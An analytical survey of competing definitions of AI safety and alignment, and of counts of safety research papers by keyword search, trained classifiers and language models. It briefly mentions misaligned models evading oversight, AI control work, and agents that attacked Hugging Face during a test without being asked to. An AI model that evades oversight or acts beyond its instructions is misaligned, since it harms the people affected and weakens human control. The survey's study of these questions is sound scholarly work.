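*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that researchers treat a safety claim as a conjecture and try hard to refute it. On this view, they learn more from the 0.1% of cases that failed than from a score of 99.9%. The paper applies the same rule to alignment and safety, which makes sense because researchers in both want to show that a system will not do certain things. But researchers testing alignment look for cases where the system works against its developer, while those testing safety also have to consider the harm it might do while carrying out the developer's wishes.

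### Calling the whole field "alignment"

Großmann quotes MIRI as arguing in 2026 that AI development should stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". He objects that this treats alignment as a problem people can solve once and for all, after which development can safely resume. MIRI was writing about human extinction, and solving alignment might remove much of that danger. But people who use "alignment" to mean all AI safety work can easily overlook problems that would remain even if every system did what its operator wanted.

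Misuse is the clearest example of how alignment and safety can differ. If researchers judge alignment by how reliably a system carries out its users' tasks, an assistant that helps a stalker find his former wife scores better than one that refuses. Judging alignment by the developer's intentions changes this result only if the developer wanted the system to refuse.

Alignment is also not directly concerned with the effects a system has once people use it, as Anwar and colleagues note. A researcher could establish that the prescribing assistant is trying to help doctors without learning that one clinic has no guard program and has cut its pharmacist's job.

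Structural harm is harder still to describe as a failure of alignment. Suppose every petrol station in a town uses an agent to set its prices, and each agent is aligned with its owner. Each agent learns that it can charge more as long as the others do the same, and soon drivers across the town pay more. Checking the agents one at a time would reveal no misalignment. Großmann argues more generally that aligned individual systems can form harmful groups, and that aligning a whole group does not guarantee a good outcome once it interacts with people and institutions.

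One response is to widen the meaning of alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises the question of whether developers should consider other people's preferences and wellbeing as well as the user's. It notes that models trained to satisfy users' preferences can harm society, for example when companies pursue user engagement and misinformation spreads as a result. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* observes that research has tended to focus on a single operator, and argues for collectively agreed principles. Under this wider meaning, the stalker's assistant and the petrol stations could both count as alignment problems.

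The drawback is that one word then covers aims that can conflict. Jha and colleagues give the example of training a model to invent fewer facts, which makes it more reliable and may reduce the spread of misinformation. But researchers who worry about an AI takeover may object, because the training also makes the model more capable, and a more capable misaligned model might be better at evading oversight. Jha and colleagues argue that such trade-offs are possible but do not measure the size of the effect.

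They recommend that researchers use more specific terms, tell policymakers that "alignment" has several meanings, and set up separate conferences and pools of reviewers for the different aims. Otherwise, a minister who hears that a new model is "better aligned" may assume it is harder to misuse, when its developer means only that it follows instructions more reliably.

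## Arguments over how wide the definition should be

Jha and colleagues want to replace "alignment" with several narrower terms. By contrast, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field of AI safety should cover every kind of harm from AI, from biased lending to human extinction. They say they care about the terminology only because a field's boundaries affect research and policy.

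### The Safety Conception and its rivals

Under a proposal called the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This would include both a study of why a lending model gives lower scores to minority applicants and work on a method for keeping a future system under control.

They compare this with two narrower views. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, work counts as AI safety to the extent that it uses the distinctive methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks.

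Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked but often apply a different one. Philosophers call the concept people believe they are using their "manifest" concept, and the one that guides how they use the word their "operative" concept. A café owner's manifest concept of a regular might be anyone who comes in every week, but if she gives the regulars' discount only to people she likes, her operative concept is based on friendship.

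Their evidence for such a gap in AI safety is rather weak. They cite, for example, the mission statement of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, which gives the danger that powerful misaligned AI poses to civilisation as the reason the site exists. But a mission statement is also something people profess. Finding the operative concept would require looking at which papers reviewers accept and which applicants get money. Some of the definitions they cite in support of the Safety Conception are also narrower than it is. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for instance, covers only unintended harm.

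Kirk-Giannini's other work may be an example of the gap. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, define AI safety broadly, as a field focused on mitigating harms from AI systems. But the research directions they list include supervising systems more capable than their designers, understanding models' inner workings, and corrigibility, which are all familiar alignment topics. They chose directions where philosophers can contribute most, so the list may reflect their expertise more than their concept of the field.

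### What the definition is for

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want a definition that explains what unites the field's typical projects and helps reduce the harm that AI causes.

The field's projects need something to unite them. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power does very different work from an engineer who builds anomaly detectors, but both hope to prevent harm. The Catastrophic Conception is a weaker explanation of what unites them, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. It also separates problems that have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text.

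The Engineering Conception would exclude Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, Gabriel's work on values and proposals to license large training runs. It may exclude less than Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest, since Dobbe used system safety to analyse the Dutch benefits scandal, including the institutions involved, but it would still leave out much of the philosophy.

A shared aim may not be enough to make a field, though. Crash-test engineers, chemists who study exhaust fumes and planners who study how motorways divide neighbourhoods all want to reduce harm from cars, but they work in different fields.

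The Safety Conception defines the field by its aim, which gives it the same problem that Harding and Kirk-Giannini find in the Catastrophic Conception. They object that two papers could report similar experiments and only the one that mentioned future systems would count as safety research. Similarly, if two teams made the same improvement to a diagnostic model, one to prevent wrong diagnoses and the other to win a contract, only the first would be doing AI safety under the Safety Conception. Reviewers would have to judge motives, and applicants can easily adjust their stated motives to suit a funder.

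### Three imagined research communities

For the second purpose, reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by the harm from AI they can be expected to prevent, and governments choose expert advisers on the same basis. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. In the Engineering Scenario, all harm counts, but projects must use engineering methods and advisers must be engineers.

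They conclude that the Safe Scenario would prevent the most harm. They argue that under the Catastrophic Scenario, the field would lose experts on present harms whose ideas might also help with catastrophes, and companies could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

If the estimates are good, the Safe Scenario wins almost by definition. Let *h*(*i*) be the harm that project *i* would prevent, let *A* be all the projects, and let *C* be only those that a narrower community allows. Then

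max *h*(*i*) over *A* ≥ max *h*(*i*) over *C*,

because anyone free to choose from *A* can also choose whatever is in *C*. The same holds for a choice of ten projects. But the result depends on knowing *h*, and a community has only estimates.

Suppose a foundation can pay for ten projects. Ten applicants want to fix hospital software, and accident records show that each project would save 50 lives. Another 20 want to work on catastrophic risks. Each of their projects would save 10 lives on average, but nobody can measure this, and the foundation estimates that ten of them would save 100 lives each and the other ten only one each. It funds the ten projects with the highest estimates, all of them on catastrophic risks, and saves 100 lives in total, when it would have saved 500 if a rule had restricted it to hospital software.

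Poor estimates can also be a reason for the opposite restriction. If each catastrophe project would save 1,000 lives but the foundation counts anything it cannot measure as zero, it will fund the hospital projects and save 500 lives, instead of the 10,000 that a fund reserved for catastrophes would have saved.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that a careful foundation would correct for its errors and still be ranking by expected harm reduction. That is true, but to make the correction the foundation would need a record of how wrong its past guesses were, and no such record can exist for human extinction.

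Philosophers disagree even about whether alignment research does more good than harm. Inchul Yum extends the worry that alignment helps malicious users, arguing that progress on it probably increases harm overall. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, gives reasons to doubt this. With that unsettled, a funder is unlikely to be able to rank individual alignment projects precisely.

### Specialists and neglected problems

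Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, and they say AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), the technology journalist Reed Albergotti objects to lumping these problems together. He compares AI safety with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects people from physical harm at work, and asks readers to imagine the agency also having to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He says no single agency or profession could deal with every effect of AI.

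This is a good argument for having specialists, but one field can include many kinds, as medicine includes heart surgeons and dermatologists. The argument is more persuasive against merging teams, because testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes different knowledge from checking a hiring tool for discrimination. A manager responsible for both might also give most of her attention to complaints from the hiring tool's customers, since no such weapon has harmed anyone yet.

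Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry about neglect by arguing that, in the Safe Scenario, work on catastrophes would lose only its *automatic* priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it would not. Their reply is sound for a community that ranks projects well. But real funders also respond to scandals and elections, so a reserved budget could protect work on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. It could equally protect work on discrimination from funders who think only about extinction.

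The case for a separate field devoted to catastrophic risks depends partly on whether people can learn from mistakes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, contrasts Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun. Yampolskiy holds that a company can recover from a cybersecurity failure, but that there is no second chance with existential risks. LeCun expects people to build AI gradually and improve its guardrails as they go. Studying today's failures is a good way to prepare for later ones if LeCun is right, but if Yampolskiy is right, somebody has to work on extinction before there are any failures to learn from, which is a much stronger reason for a separate field.

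Yudkowsky told Albergotti that he wants different names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted people to be more precise and to say "deepfakes" if they meant deepfakes. A broad field can still use precise names, such as "existential safety", which already exists for the narrower topic. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their argument applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever people call it, so their dispute with Yudkowsky is also about how to organise research.

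Yudkowsky also suspected bias researchers of broadening the term to stop work on extinction risk. Krueger, by contrast, thinks people worried about extinction broadened it themselves. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that safety had always had a broad meaning and that the British government was trying to narrow it. She was referring to academic work on safe algorithms and the trust and safety teams at technology companies. That tradition exists, but the phrase was also used early on for hypothetical future machines.

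A broad definition may also cause political problems. Someone who attended a 2024 meeting of a White House advisory committee told Albergotti of a worry that putting content moderation and biological weapons under one label would make conservatives see all AI safety as "woke AI".

### Power, legitimacy and justice

Even under the Safety Conception, Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out questions about power and legitimacy, which they think people do not naturally ask in terms of harm. They also leave out justice for people AI has already harmed, transparency valued for its own sake, and research on how AI could improve people's lives. For example, explaining why a bank refused a woman a loan might help her challenge the decision without preventing any future harm.

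Suppose a town lets a company's AI system allocate its public housing. The system works faster and more fairly than the council did, and nobody ends up with a worse home. A resident could still object that nobody elected the company. On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view this may be a serious objection, but it is not about AI safety.

They do not draw this line consistently. Their introduction lists "private concentration of power and resources" among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety. Many people who worry about concentrated power don't separate the harm it does from the right to hold it, though one could say that only the harm is a safety matter. *alignment is not all you need*, a forum post, imagines that people have prevented malfunctions and misuse and solved alignment, and says "we're still not safe". Whoever controlled the most advanced systems would essentially control the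 world's capacity to produce things, which would be dangerous even if they had not yet hurt anyone.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli describe how the meaning of safety has spread without saying whether this is good or bad overall. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual widening of words connected with harm. Vertical creep extends a word to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. People later applied the word to single or unintended acts (vertical creep) and to adults in offices and messages online (horizontal creep).

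Fearnley and Habli describe how AI safety has crept beyond engineers' traditional concern with health, property and the environment. It has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustices, such as biased hiring and damage to democracy, as well as existential risk. It has also expanded vertically, from physical injury and severe psychological damage to moods and emotional wellbeing. They attribute much of this to the technology. Unlike a lift or a railway signal, a chatbot can keep up an intimate conversation with a lonely person for months.

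Which topics count as new to AI safety depends on where the definition starts. Existential risk is new to a definition based on safety engineering, while biased hiring is new to one based on the early writers who used the phrase "AI safety".

The definition of AI safety is still widening to include less severe harms, a process known as vertical creep. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a class of safety concerns that would not exist, or would be very different, if people had no emotions. These include gradual estrangement from one's own feelings, and the harm to friends and family when someone turns to a chatbot instead of them. The paper cites a teenager who died by suicide after a recommendation system showed them more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content. Testing one recommendation at a time could miss this kind of harm because it builds up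 over many recommendations.

"Vertical" is a slightly misleading word for this case, because a death is not a mild harm. Ifländer and colleagues' definition does cover much milder harms, however, and it counts some effects as harmful even if the person affected does not see them that way. A researcher could therefore record harm to a user who says the chatbot has made her happier. The user may be wrong, but someone would have to decide when to overrule her.

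Fearnley and Habli see two main benefits in concept creep. Risk assessments can cover more of what AI does to people, including how different risks interact. Safety cases may also become clearer, because a developer can no longer assume everyone knows which harms "safe" refers to. The clinic's supplier, for example, would have to say whether its claim covers only overdoses or also worse treatment for patients who write poor English. These hopes are reasonable, but Fearnley and Habli offer no case where a broader definition has reduced harm.

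The drawbacks of a wide definition include conflict within the field. After the British government's AI safety summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Others object to including existential risk, partly because they don't want their work associated with effective altruism. Widening the definition may have made these quarrels worse, though groups that compete for money and influence would probably quarrel whatever the field was called.

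Blurred boundaries can also make it unclear who is responsible. If damage to democracy is a matter for both safety teams and politicians, each may leave it to the other. A company that counts privacy, fairness and usefulness as parts of safety also cannot easily say how much safety it gave up to make a product more useful. At worst, it can present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept could become "operationally meaningless", but also that the traditional definition may miss real harms. They ask people to state which definition they are using.

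### Whose safety?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a pluralistic conception of AI safety that includes people with different motives and methods. They say that tying the field to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. They support their case with a review of published research, which found a wide range of practical work on current systems. Evidence that the field is broad does not settle whether it *should* be. They also say that existential risk remains an important subject.

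Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar are more concerned with who sets the field's goals. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they call the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argue that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI. They include protecting human rights, social justice and democracy in making AI safe. Later that year Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), it brought together safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability and transparency. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, wrote that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, though it was unclear what role they should have.

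Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that the field's usual idea of catastrophe depends on whose lives people have in mind. They quote Tegmark as saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". In their view, racism against Black people has been catastrophic, because it was used to justify slavery and colonialism. They report that most safety frameworks published by leading AI companies set no threshold for racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discrimination in some form.

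Tegmark's remark is true if everyone has died, but how much to spend on preventing extinction also depends on how likely extinction is and whether the spending would help. Silva and Oduro also draw on work that traces the intellectual roots of AI safety partly to eugenics. Even if that history is right, whether an AI system could kill everyone is a separate question.

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that the word "safety" hides some harms. He argues that people ordinarily call something safe if nothing unexpected or undesirable *visibly* happens. Suppose a company's software, which has no bug and has not been hacked, rejects a woman's job application for reasons connected with her sex. If it gives no reason for its decision, she cannot prove discrimination and may never suspect it, and the company can go on calling its software safe. He therefore wants developers to disclose their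 code and data, the objectives they give a system, and the reasons for each decision. He fears that without this disclosure, the safety label will give harmful AI a "veneer".

His complaint best fits governments' 2023 announcements. The Safety Conception would count the woman's rejection as a harm, and many technical definitions include research on understanding models' decisions. But that research mostly helps developers look inside their own systems, which does little for a rejected applicant. Broadening the definition would not help her either unless someone could detect the discrimination.

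Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thinks that even a broad definition can do damage. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023), he fears that such a definition will turn disputes about power into routine auditing. He draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence" by white mobs. In her account, the promise made lawful violence by the state seem more legitimate, and reformers ended up modernising the police. Something similar could happen in a warehouse where software times every movement. An auditor might confirm that the software treats all the workers equally, although they object to the constant surveillance. The historical parallel shows how this could happen, but not that audits of AI will usually have this effect.

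### "Responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, would rather drop the term "AI safety". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, a letter he wrote during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he argues, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that AI is a general-purpose technology and, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. He prefers "responsible AI" because it reminds people that they are responsible for what they build and how they use it.

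Ng does not want to ignore harms such as sexual deepfakes, misinformation, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive applications, a wider range than the Catastrophic Conception allows. He also believes the 2023 summit wasted time on "science-fiction AI fears" and slowed AI development in Europe, though the letter gives no evidence of the slowdown.

He accepts that some products are different. An aeroplane can be unsafe even with a skilled and attentive pilot, because of how its makers built it. The laptop is a good comparison for a chatbot that drafts an email and leaves a person to decide whether to send it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test were more like the aeroplane, because nobody had asked them to attack it.

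## Counts of the research literature

The apparent size of the field depends on what counts as AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who argue for a pluralistic definition, reviewed 383 papers from a search that closed in November 2023. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, estimated in *Still a drop in the bucket* that about 45,000 articles on AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023.

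This gap arises partly because a reviewer picks papers to read closely, while ETO wanted to measure a whole field. The two also used different operational definitions, the rules for deciding what counts as AI safety. Such a rule can be a list of keywords, a classifier trained on examples or a set of instructions to a language model, and each type tends to produce different errors.

### Searching for words

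Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers (snowballing). They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left about one in seven.

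They sorted the 383 papers by the risk each one addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

1. noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data
2. lack of monitoring, including models that nobody can interpret
3. system misspecification, or misunderstanding what a system is required to do
4. lack of control enforcement, including goals that don't match people's preferences
5. unsafe exploration by learning agents
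6. adversarial attacks
7. conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, including agents that rewrite themselves and malevolent superintelligence

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh's article for Tech Policy Press, concludes that published research doesn't closely match the idea that AI safety is about preventing extinction. It reports that most of the papers deal with ordinary failures of current systems.

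The search terms account for some of this result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, and almost any paper on building a classifier to cope with mislabelled photographs will use it. A paper on AI systems that deceive their overseers might not use any of the three words. The requirement for a safety motive should have removed many irrelevant papers on robustness, so the keyword is unlikely to explain the whole ranking. Rerunning the search without "robust" would show how much of the ranking the keyword explains.

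The review also leaves out online forums, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, and much of the discussion of existential risk takes place there. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv but 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. The review is therefore good evidence that many peer-reviewed safety papers concern everyday problems, but weak evidence of how much of all safety work concerns them.

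Keyword searches can also bring in papers on older techniques that few people would now associate with AI safety. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, used a separate search for each of 11 topics, including ethics, policy, interpretability and reward hacking. They adjusted the searches until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers the searches missed, and they dropped verification as a topic because they could not find a search that worked for it. Two older techniques, decision trees (1,017 papers) and fuzzy systems (929), were among the most frequent keywords in the results. Decision trees probably appear so often because people can read them, which makes them useful for explaining a decision.

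### A broad definition and a trained classifier

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Acharya, 2022), CSET's earlier map of the literature, reported eight clusters of papers but covered only three technical topics. ETO's definition is much broader, chosen to capture most of what people plausibly mean by AI safety. ETO counts research directly concerned with making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness, alignment, explainability, unwanted bias and the training of users.

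The definition usually excludes most work on privacy, arguments about what fairness means, and indirect effects such as AI destabilising a form of government. Policy research rarely qualifies. Research agendas don't qualify, so on a strict reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably not be AI safety research.

CSET staff first applied the definition to articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple labelling rules based on keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication, and kept each rule only if at least 74% of the articles it labelled were labelled correctly. ETO used these rules to label a training set, trained a classifier on it, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its collection.

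ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Annual output had grown by 315%. The update that counted 45,000 articles found growth of 312% between 2018 and 2023, but the share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research was growing too.

ETO warns that its classifier sometimes flags the wrong articles, and these errors distort the count more when safety articles are rare. Suppose 15 in every 1,000 AI articles are about safety. A classifier finds 12 of them but also flags 1% of the others, which is about 10 articles. It reports 22 safety articles, or 2.2%, and nearly half of them are mistakes. If the true number then doubled to 30, the classifier would find 24 and still wrongly flag about 10 others, so its count would rise by only about half. A steady reported share of 2% could hide some real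 growth. Using the publication year to classify articles could have the opposite effect, because a rule that treats recent articles as more likely to be about safety could make the count grow even if the true share did not.

ETO's latest tables cover 2019 to 2024 and list 11,829 articles with an American author. That is 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles in all. These figures do not seem comparable with those in the previous edition, where 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The new period drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the American total should have risen, but it fell. ETO probably changed something between editions, such as the collection of articles, the records of where authors work or the classifier.

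### Asking a language model

Recent counts give the job of sorting papers to a language model. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post from 2026, covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A model called DeepSeek V4 Flash read the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019 and put it into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on frontier systems and misalignment
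- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. The largest relative rise was from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024.

This definition is much narrower than ETO's. Many of the papers on noise and outliers that dominate Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review would presumably count as reliability rather than safety, and a study of biased lending would count as ethics. The post includes the model's reasons for each decision, so anyone can look for mistakes, but it includes no comparison with human judgements.

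Silva and Oduro used a similar definition for 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The other count gives 6.1% for 2025, but the two could easily share the same errors because both include the same three machine learning conferences and both used models from the DeepSeek family with similar classes.

Silva and Oduro did more to check their results. They repeated the work on samples with a model from another family and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

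κ = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

Here *p* is the proportion of papers on which the models agree, and *c* is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.89, which is high, for whether a paper was a candidate for safety or ethics at all. The models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a central concern of the paper or only a side note, but kappa was only 0.46, which implies that *c* was about 72%. Two judges who each accept most papers will often agree by chance.

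One of the two researchers then labelled the 131 cases where the models disagreed, and agreed with the original model in 96 of them. This check cannot reveal mistakes that both models made. Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which treats robustness and explainability as safety. The ethics labels agreed closely, but the safety labels differed because the two studies defined safety differently.

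### The same papers under different definitions

Silva and Oduro's figures also allow a comparison of definitions using the same papers and model. Their first pass classed 3,172 papers as AI safety, or 4.6% of the total. Removing those that mentioned safety only as a side note left 2,182, or 3.1%. Adding the papers they classed as ethics, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition roughly would, brings the count to 6,408, or 9.2%.

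The definition also changes the growth rate measured from the same abstracts. Under the narrow definition, safety's share of accepted papers grew about 13-fold between 2020 and 2025. If ethics papers are included, the share rose from 5.1% to 12.4%. That increase is less than 2.5-fold because conferences were already accepting many ethics papers in 2020.

Definitions also affect which harms appear to be missing. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because their own rule classifies most papers about social bias as ethics. They therefore also checked the wording of 254 papers focused on race, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety. This is better evidence that researchers keep the vocabularies of safety and ethics separate, though a researcher who writes "bias" might still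 agree that biased systems are unsafe.

Another approach is to classify papers by the conference that published them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, expanded their collection of safety papers to 1,780 by adding work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They compared these with 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, all of which they counted as ethics. But about two thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's data appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language, and 63 safety papers appeared at ethics conferences. Classifying by conference therefore misses a lot of ethics research and mislabels some safety research.

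Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantively with the other field. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. The researchers also scored a subset themselves, and their agreement with the model was modest (kappas of 0.48 and 0.38). The kappas rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, but these higher figures are harder to interpret because they partly measure how persuasive the reasons were. The overall pattern is still probably right, since most papers in both collections never mentioned the other field.

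### Crowded and neglected topics

Interpretability is a large topic in nearly every count. It accounts for 28% of the safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* and 35% of those in Silva and Oduro's data. Juric and colleagues found that it contributed more than any other topic to the field's growth up to 2019, but they included all explainable AI, most of which the 2026 post puts in a different class. Much of the earlier work aimed to make a program's decisions understandable, while many current researchers try to work out how a large neural network operates.

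Alignment training and red-teaming are crowded too. In Silva and Oduro's data, these two topics and interpretability make up 72% of safety papers.

Other topics have hardly any papers, including control (limiting the damage from a model that may be misaligned), "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it) and biological risks. The 2026 post found nine papers on control, five on model organisms and three on biological risks. Silva and Oduro found two, three and one, respectively.

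These low counts warrant caution because the model assigns each paper to one main topic. A paper that uses interpretability tools to catch a deceptive model could be counted under either interpretability or deception. Control, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risks together account for 28 papers in Silva and Oduro's data and 101 in the 2026 post. The post includes papers from 2026, which probably explains part of the difference, but the two sets of instructions may also have led to different classifications of similar papers.

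Silva and Oduro say that catastrophic risks are almost absent from peer-reviewed AI safety research, although these risks are the main public argument for the field. This is true of papers *about* those risks, but a researcher studying how people could supervise very capable models may be worried about catastrophe without mentioning it in the abstract. Some work on biological weapons also stays unpublished for good reason.

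The choice of source can also make a topic look neglected. The 2026 post found only 26 papers on policy and governance, but policy researchers have little reason to submit to ICML. These counts have no separate class for assurance. But Lee and colleagues searched specifically for research on safety cases for AI, selected 112 studies and found a sharp rise from 2024.

### What companies publish

AI companies' publications show similar gaps and raise similar measurement problems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, looking for work on developing AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse. It counted only papers that appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there.

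Of the 80 papers they found, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. Only one was about model organisms, and none were about control or the risks of interactions between AI systems. They also considered the companies' incentives. For example, better human feedback makes a chatbot more useful to customers, so a company has commercial reasons to study it. They expected research on model organisms, interactions between systems and designs with built-in safety to progress slowly without outside funding.

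These figures cover 2022 to 2024 and include so few papers that small errors matter. An earlier version of the report omitted some papers because of bugs in the code. In the comments on *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a forum post about the report, a reader said the report still missed interpretability papers from Google DeepMind. Adding five of these would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 28%.

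Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* later covered 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all published up to 2025. A language model classified each one from its title alone. Safety's share appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But a reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website that Finke's program had not searched, so the missing posts may explain part of the fall.

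Companies also keep much of their other research secret, which can raise safety's share of what they publish even when they do no more safety work. If a company carries out 20 safety projects and 80 projects to make its models more capable, and publishes all of them, safety makes up 20% of its published projects. If it instead withholds 60 of the capability projects to protect them from competitors, safety's share rises to 50%.

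### Why the shares do not form a trend

| Count | What counts as AI safety | Papers covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a safety motive | Two databases and snowballing, to November 2023 | 383 papers |
| ETO, first edition | Making systems work as intended with few side effects, including bias and explainability | English-language AI articles, 2017–2022 | 2% |
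| ETO, update | The same broad definition | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Delaney and colleagues | Developing systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks | Three companies, January 2022–July 2024 | 80 papers |
| Silva and Oduro | Frontier systems and catastrophic risk, as more than a side note | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 3.1% overall; 0.5% rising to 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Frontier systems and misalignment | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 4.2% overall; 0.3% rising to 8.3% |

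The shares of 2% from 2022, 6.4% from 2025 and 8.3% from 2026 do not establish that the share rose steeply, because the definition and the set of papers both change between them. ETO's 2% implies a total of roughly 2.25 million articles, if 45,000 of them were about safety. That total includes a great deal of applied work that would never appear at a leading machine learning conference, which is how ETO can have the broadest definition in the table and nearly the lowest share.

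The counts also cover different periods. More than 90% of the safety papers in the 2026 post date from 2024 or later, which ETO's two published shares do not cover. In 2023, the last year both sources cover, safety made up 1.5% of conference papers by the post's count.

A trend within one count is more reliable, because the rule and the conferences stay much the same. The rise from 0.3% to 8.3% is far too large to come from a few classifier errors, but some of it could reflect changes in how people write. The classifier uses only titles and abstracts, so a researcher can get an interpretability paper counted as safety research by adding a sentence about misalignment to the abstract, without changing the experiment.

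### Attention and its causes

These counts are reasonable evidence of how much attention a topic gets. Conferences now accept many more papers on the alignment and inner workings of advanced models than they did in 2019, but they accept very few on control. The counts don't show whether the research is any good. They also don't show how much research a neglected topic deserves, since a field might need 500 papers on one problem and only five on another.

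Counts of papers also can't show that a definition of AI safety caused researchers to choose their topics. The steep rise in 2024 came soon after the British government's safety summit, but ChatGPT had appeared about a year before the summit, and millions of people had begun using a kind of model that researchers could red-team, align and try to interpret. Many researchers might have studied those problems whatever the field was called.

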